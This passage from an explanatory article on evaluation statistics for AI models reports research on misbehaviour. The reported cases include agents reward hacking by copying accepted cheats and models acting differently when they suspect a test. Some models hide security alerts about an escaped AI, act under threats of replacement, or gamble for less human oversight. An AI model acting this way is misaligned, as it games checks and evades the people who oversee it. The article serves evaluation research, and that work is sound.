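A simple approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs. Developers can use the same formula to calculate how many independent harmless cases they need to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. One of Gao's tests had only 23 such cases, fewer than the 29 needed to guarantee a rate of at most 10%, so no threshold qualified.

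These numbers hold only if the detector catches all misconduct. If it catches only 80%, excluding a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,744 runs without an alarm. Repeating the same prompts may also add little. If researchers run 100 prompts 30 times each, and the model's conduct depends almost entirely on the prompt, the 3,000 runs contain little more information than 100 would. Without an alarm, they would exclude only misconduct on more than about 3% of prompts. The runs also have to resemble real use. If the model recognises the test and behaves better in it, no number of runs can rule out misconduct outside the test.

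Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high. At a million runs a day, it would mean about 1,000 cases of misconduct daily.

### Why small samples underestimate entropy

Ten samples can also miss some of a model's possible answers, which makes its entropy look too low. Suppose a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its true entropy is 0.199 nats. Ten samples all match 60% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and the average estimate is 0.147 nats. If a model has K possible meanings, the average shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2n) for n samples, so it is largest where the model is most uncertain. An entropy threshold that researchers fitted with ten samples is therefore wrong for five or fifty samples.

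McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed the shortfall on five models by comparing estimates from small samples with ones from 100 samples. They borrowed a remedy from ecologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species turn up only once, there are probably more to find. The share of the distribution that the sample covers is estimated as

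C = 1 − (number of meanings seen once) / n

In the sotorasib example, ten answers split into groups of six, three and one. Only one meaning appears exactly once, so C is 0.9. An existing correction, the Chao–Shen estimator, multiplies each share by C and gives extra weight to rare meanings, because a sample is more likely to miss them. This raises the entropy estimate from 0.898 to 1.057 nats. McCabe and colleagues refined the correction with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. On biomedical questions, this cut the average squared error for Mistral from 2.04 to 0.73.

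If all ten answers match, no meaning appears exactly once, so the Chao–Shen estimate stays at 0. Ciosek and colleagues avoid this by first using a small set of other questions to learn how many meanings a question's answers are likely to have. In the simplest version, with two possible meanings and every split of probability between them equally likely beforehand, ten matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.25 nats. Their full method also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. If a model gave one answer a probability of 0.9, its entropy can't be very high, so even a single sample is informative. The method can draw more samples for questions whose estimates are still uncertain.

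Small samples create a second distortion when measuring calibration. Suppose a model is split evenly between two answers on every question, and each answer is right half the time. In ten samples, the leading answer averages a 62% share, so the model appears overconfident by 12 percentage points even though it is perfectly calibrated. With 100 samples, the apparent gap is 4 points. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that measured expected calibration error on questions about medical images fell as the number of samples grew, and concluded that 10 to 20 samples were enough for stable estimates.

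In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) replace random samples with beam search, which looks for the most probable distinct answers and weights each by its probability. When answers were short, 30% to 50% of ten random samples were duplicates, which wasted computation, and estimates varied between runs. They prove that beam search has a smaller error than random sampling if its ten answers cover more than 84% of the total probability, and its error can be smaller even when they cover less. In one example, a model is asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. All five random samples are "Canberra", which gives that answer a confidence of 100%, while beam search gives it 90%. The 90% is a better estimate of the model's confidence, but the answer is still wrong, because the capital is Melbourne.

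Beam search suits answers of a few words. An agent's run may contain thousands of tokens, and the ten most probable runs would account for almost none of the total probability, so researchers still have to run the agent many times to estimate how often it misbehaves.

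## Tests that need no ground truth

Researchers don't need to know the right answer to check whether a test gives the same result each time. Psychologists call this consistency "reliability" and distinguish it from validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A perfectly reliable test can still be invalid. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies these ideas to AI models, warns against sycophancy tests that only measure politeness. Such a test could give an honest but polite model the same bad score every time.

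Psychologists check test–retest reliability by giving the same person the same test twice, and parallel-forms reliability by comparing versions that should be equivalent. Running one prompt ten times, as in semantic entropy, is a test–retest check. It can't show whether different wording would change the answer, or whether the answer predicts what the model does in other situations.

### Repeated prompts and reworded prompts

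In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of reliability. In their base task, a model chooses between a guaranteed number of tokens (here, points in a game) and a gamble that gives 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise. The guaranteed amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens, and the researchers ran each of the 11 choices 50 times. The amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the guaranteed tokens is its certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral model, which chooses by average payoff alone, switches at about 9.5 tokens. A cautious model switches at a lower amount.

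Sampling stability is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same. Perturbation stability is the largest difference in the certainty equivalent when the researchers change details that shouldn't matter. For both measures, higher numbers mean less stability. The researchers tried 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences, such as a note that a financial adviser will review the answer. They also changed the order of the options, the response format, and whether the model saw all 11 choices together.

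| Model | Same prompt | Rewordings | Added sentences | Order | Choices together or apart | Response format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, but this gets the direction of the scale backwards. The columns for rewordings and added sentences also leave out the most variable fifth of the results, so they understate the largest shifts. This omission matters more for misalignment than for gambling, because an auditor may need to find the single wording that triggers misconduct.

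Repeating a question with the same wording can miss a large inconsistency, as results from a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, show. Mikaelson and colleagues left this model out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. On a question about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. Someone who repeated only one version would have found fairly consistent behavior and wrongly expected the same on the other.

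The researchers also tested 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. Both kinds of stability generally improved with each generation, though there were a few exceptions among the smaller models, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. The full-size models also became less cautious. Their certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is almost exactly risk-neutral.

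Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that these trends have one cause, which is that newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff of each option and choose the option with the larger one. That calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. The early models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the choices together or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. If they are right, the answers are stable because the models use a procedure for solving this kind of problem, and the stability needn't reflect a lasting attitude to risk.

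Changing the stakes supports that reading. The researchers replaced tokens with dollars and raised the gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the average payoff. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable model in the table, the sure amount it would accept went from about 5% below the average payoff to about 15% below. Near-perfect repeatability on the token gamble did not predict either change.

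Stable conduct can also be undesirable. In the autonomy question, the sure option lets the AI make a fixed share of decisions without human review, and the gamble may give it a far larger share. In the published examples, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini treated autonomy as something to maximise and took the gamble. Opus 5 chose tighter oversight, saying that oversight catches its errors. Opus 5 is the least reliable of the four by the measures in the table, but many developers would prefer its answer.

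### Whether answers predict conduct elsewhere

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent, such as whether it will cheat on a task. Psychologists would test this by comparing scores with real behaviour, a check they call criterion validity. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, reports that standard multiple-choice questionnaires had no predictive validity, with a median correlation of 0.01, even though some were reliable by the usual standard. But the comparison covered only 14 models, and its 95% interval ran from −0.47 to 0.61, so it doesn't rule out a useful correlation.

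Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They pushed models from six families towards or away from tendencies such as risk aversion and answering beyond their knowledge. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark then predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This shows that such measurement can work, but prediction is easier when models differ this much, and unmodified models may be harder to tell apart.

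How closely a model's stated values appear to match its choices can depend on how researchers ask about them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values in the abstract, then compared each ranking with the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both parts, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract part. When models could give these answers in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they rarely committed to a side. The dilemmas only test what a model says it would choose, so even a high correlation would not show how it actually behaves.

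*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows a partial substitute for ground truth from economists who survey people about what they would pay for public goods. These economists can check whether answers change as theory predicts, for example whether support for a project falls as its price rises. The paper treats passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model's judgement. It also points out that models may have learned from the published research which answers pass.

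### Changing the incentive

The same idea can help researchers investigate motives. Suppose two models that screen security alerts each dismiss an alert about an escaped AI in 20% of runs. More runs would give a more precise estimate of that rate but wouldn't explain why the models dismiss the alert. The researchers then add a note that someone else will review the alert anyway, so dismissing it would achieve nothing.

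| Model | Dismissals when they would hide the alert | Dismissals when someone else will review it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% |
| B | 20% | 20% |

Model A's behavior depends on what the dismissal would achieve, as we would expect if it were protecting the other AI. Model B may simply be careless. The standard Shi and colleagues proposed for strategic deception calls for this kind of evidence. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the note might also make model A more careful, but repeating the original prompt could never distinguish the two models.

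In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues applied this approach on a large scale, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute. They built 11 environments in which a model could act against human intentions, such as a spam filter that could hide a security warning. They studied 12 factors, independently varying 9 to 12 of them in each environment.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
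|---|---|
| A stated goal for the AI | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| A conflict between its goal and people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| A threat to replace or restrict it | Instructions on how to reason |
| Human review of its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misconduct would achieve anything | The date |
| Whether its reasoning is private | The label it uses to mark its reasoning |

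The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression, which adds up the effect of each factor on a logarithmic scale:

odds of misconduct = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting level for a given model and environment, and each c depends on the setting of one factor. An effect of ln 2 doubles the odds, which takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer log-odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%.

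The two groups of factors were compared by averaging how much each improved the regression's fit (its log-likelihood) alone and when added to the other group. Suppose the strategic factors improve the fit by 60 units alone, the others by 50 alone, and all 12 together by 100. Adding the strategic factors to the others then improves the fit by 100 − 50 = 50, so their share of the total improvement is (60 + 50)/(2 × 100), or 55%.

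In the real data, the strategic share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough evidence. It did not clearly rise or fall with capability. These are shares of what the 12 factors explained together, and in many of the cases the researchers checked, the factors explained far less than could be predicted. The split also depends on which factors the researchers chose and how strongly they varied them. For instance, a stated goal counts as strategic, but a model that acts on a goal in its system prompt may only be following instructions.

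The factor closest to the invented example, whether misconduct would achieve anything, had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that consequences didn't strongly drive the models. They caution that their cues about consequences were often subtle, and they don't know whether the models noticed them.

The rarity of misconduct creates another problem. The first versions of the environments typically produced none, so Järviniemi and colleagues revised them until some appeared. If someone revises a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, then removes the threat, misconduct will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because the revisions were fitted to the version with the threat. The researchers reduced this problem by testing revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. They acknowledge that the resulting environments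 may still be unlike ordinary use.

This method still requires a label for conduct, though not for motive. GPT-5 judged each transcript against a description of the specific act, so the label errors discussed earlier can still distort the results. What counts as misconduct is also open to dispute. In one environment, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and failing to send it counts as misconduct. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no conflict of goals. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user to clarify, which may have been reasonable. Removing the four most ambiguous environments substantially lowered the strategic share for the more capable half of the models.

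### When the model suspects a test

Some models noticed that the scenarios were artificial. GPT-5 scanned transcripts for places where a model wrote, unprompted, that it suspected a test. It found such remarks in 30% of the transcripts it scanned from Claude Opus 4.5 (69% in one environment) and in about 9% of those from the older Opus 4.1. The few apparent cases from other companies' models were ambiguous or false alarms. These figures cover only models whose reasoning the researchers could read, and a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

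Suspicion is a particular problem for experiments that change incentives, because the change can make a scenario look more like a test. In the Claude 4.5 models, adding human review or making misconduct ineffective affected expressed suspicion about as much as goal conflicts and threats did. If a model behaves better under human review, the cause may be the risk of being caught, or it may be a stronger suspicion that the scenario is a test. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how suspicion affected misconduct, but their data contained too little evidence.

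### How much depends on the persona

Researchers can also use system prompts to give a model different personas and measure how much its behaviour changes. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) gave five models five personas each: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 combinations judged one another's replies against written principles of kindness. An algorithm combined these judgements into one score per combination, giving more weight to judges that scored well themselves. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%.

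An invented example with two models and two personas shows what these percentages mean.

| Model | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The model averages, 6 and 4, each differ from the overall average of 5 by 1, so their variance is 1. Within each model, scores differ from that model's average by 2, so the variance is 4. The total variance is 5, of which the model accounts for 20% and the persona for 80%.

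If model B's two scores were swapped, the split would still be 20% and 80%, but persona 1 would help model A and hurt model B, and neither persona would have any effect on average. The 79% therefore includes all variation within a model, including cases where the same persona affects models differently. It would also change with the choice of personas. Chang and colleagues take the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems fair, but the 21% also means that a model's score under one system prompt does little to predict its score under another.

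The scores are a consensus among models and don't rely on correct answers. As a check, Chang and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without the answer key. The resulting ranking was close to the true one (rank correlation 0.77). A consensus can thus track the truth when the judges know something about the subject, but it can also repeat their shared mistakes.

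### A low rate alone and a high rate in company

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that the rate of reward hacking in one setting can be far from the rate in another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues in which an honest solution can't pass every test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests.

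Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. Vaid also put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule were the same throughout. The entropy over whether an agent cheats would be almost the same at the 7% and 94% rates, 0.25 and 0.23 nats respectively.

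In that experiment, the teams themselves produced the cheats, so agents may have seen them mostly on problems that invited cheating. Vaid ruled this out as the main explanation by planting cheats in the record. When agents saw one accepted cheat instead of none, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44% to 96%. Luna started at 44% instead of 7% probably because these agents also read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, adding that one sentence had a similar effect on agents working alone.

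Vaid also varied the incentive by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Approval clearly mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the record also showed agents a method that worked, and some used it without approval.

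These rates depend on labels too. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models that weren't shown the experimental condition confirmed or rejected the flags. In the first experiment, only 78% of the flags were right, but after Vaid revised the program, at least 99.4% were right in the next six experiments.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. If those runs were independent, the formula for clean runs would rule out a cheating rate above about 3.5%, but only in that setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
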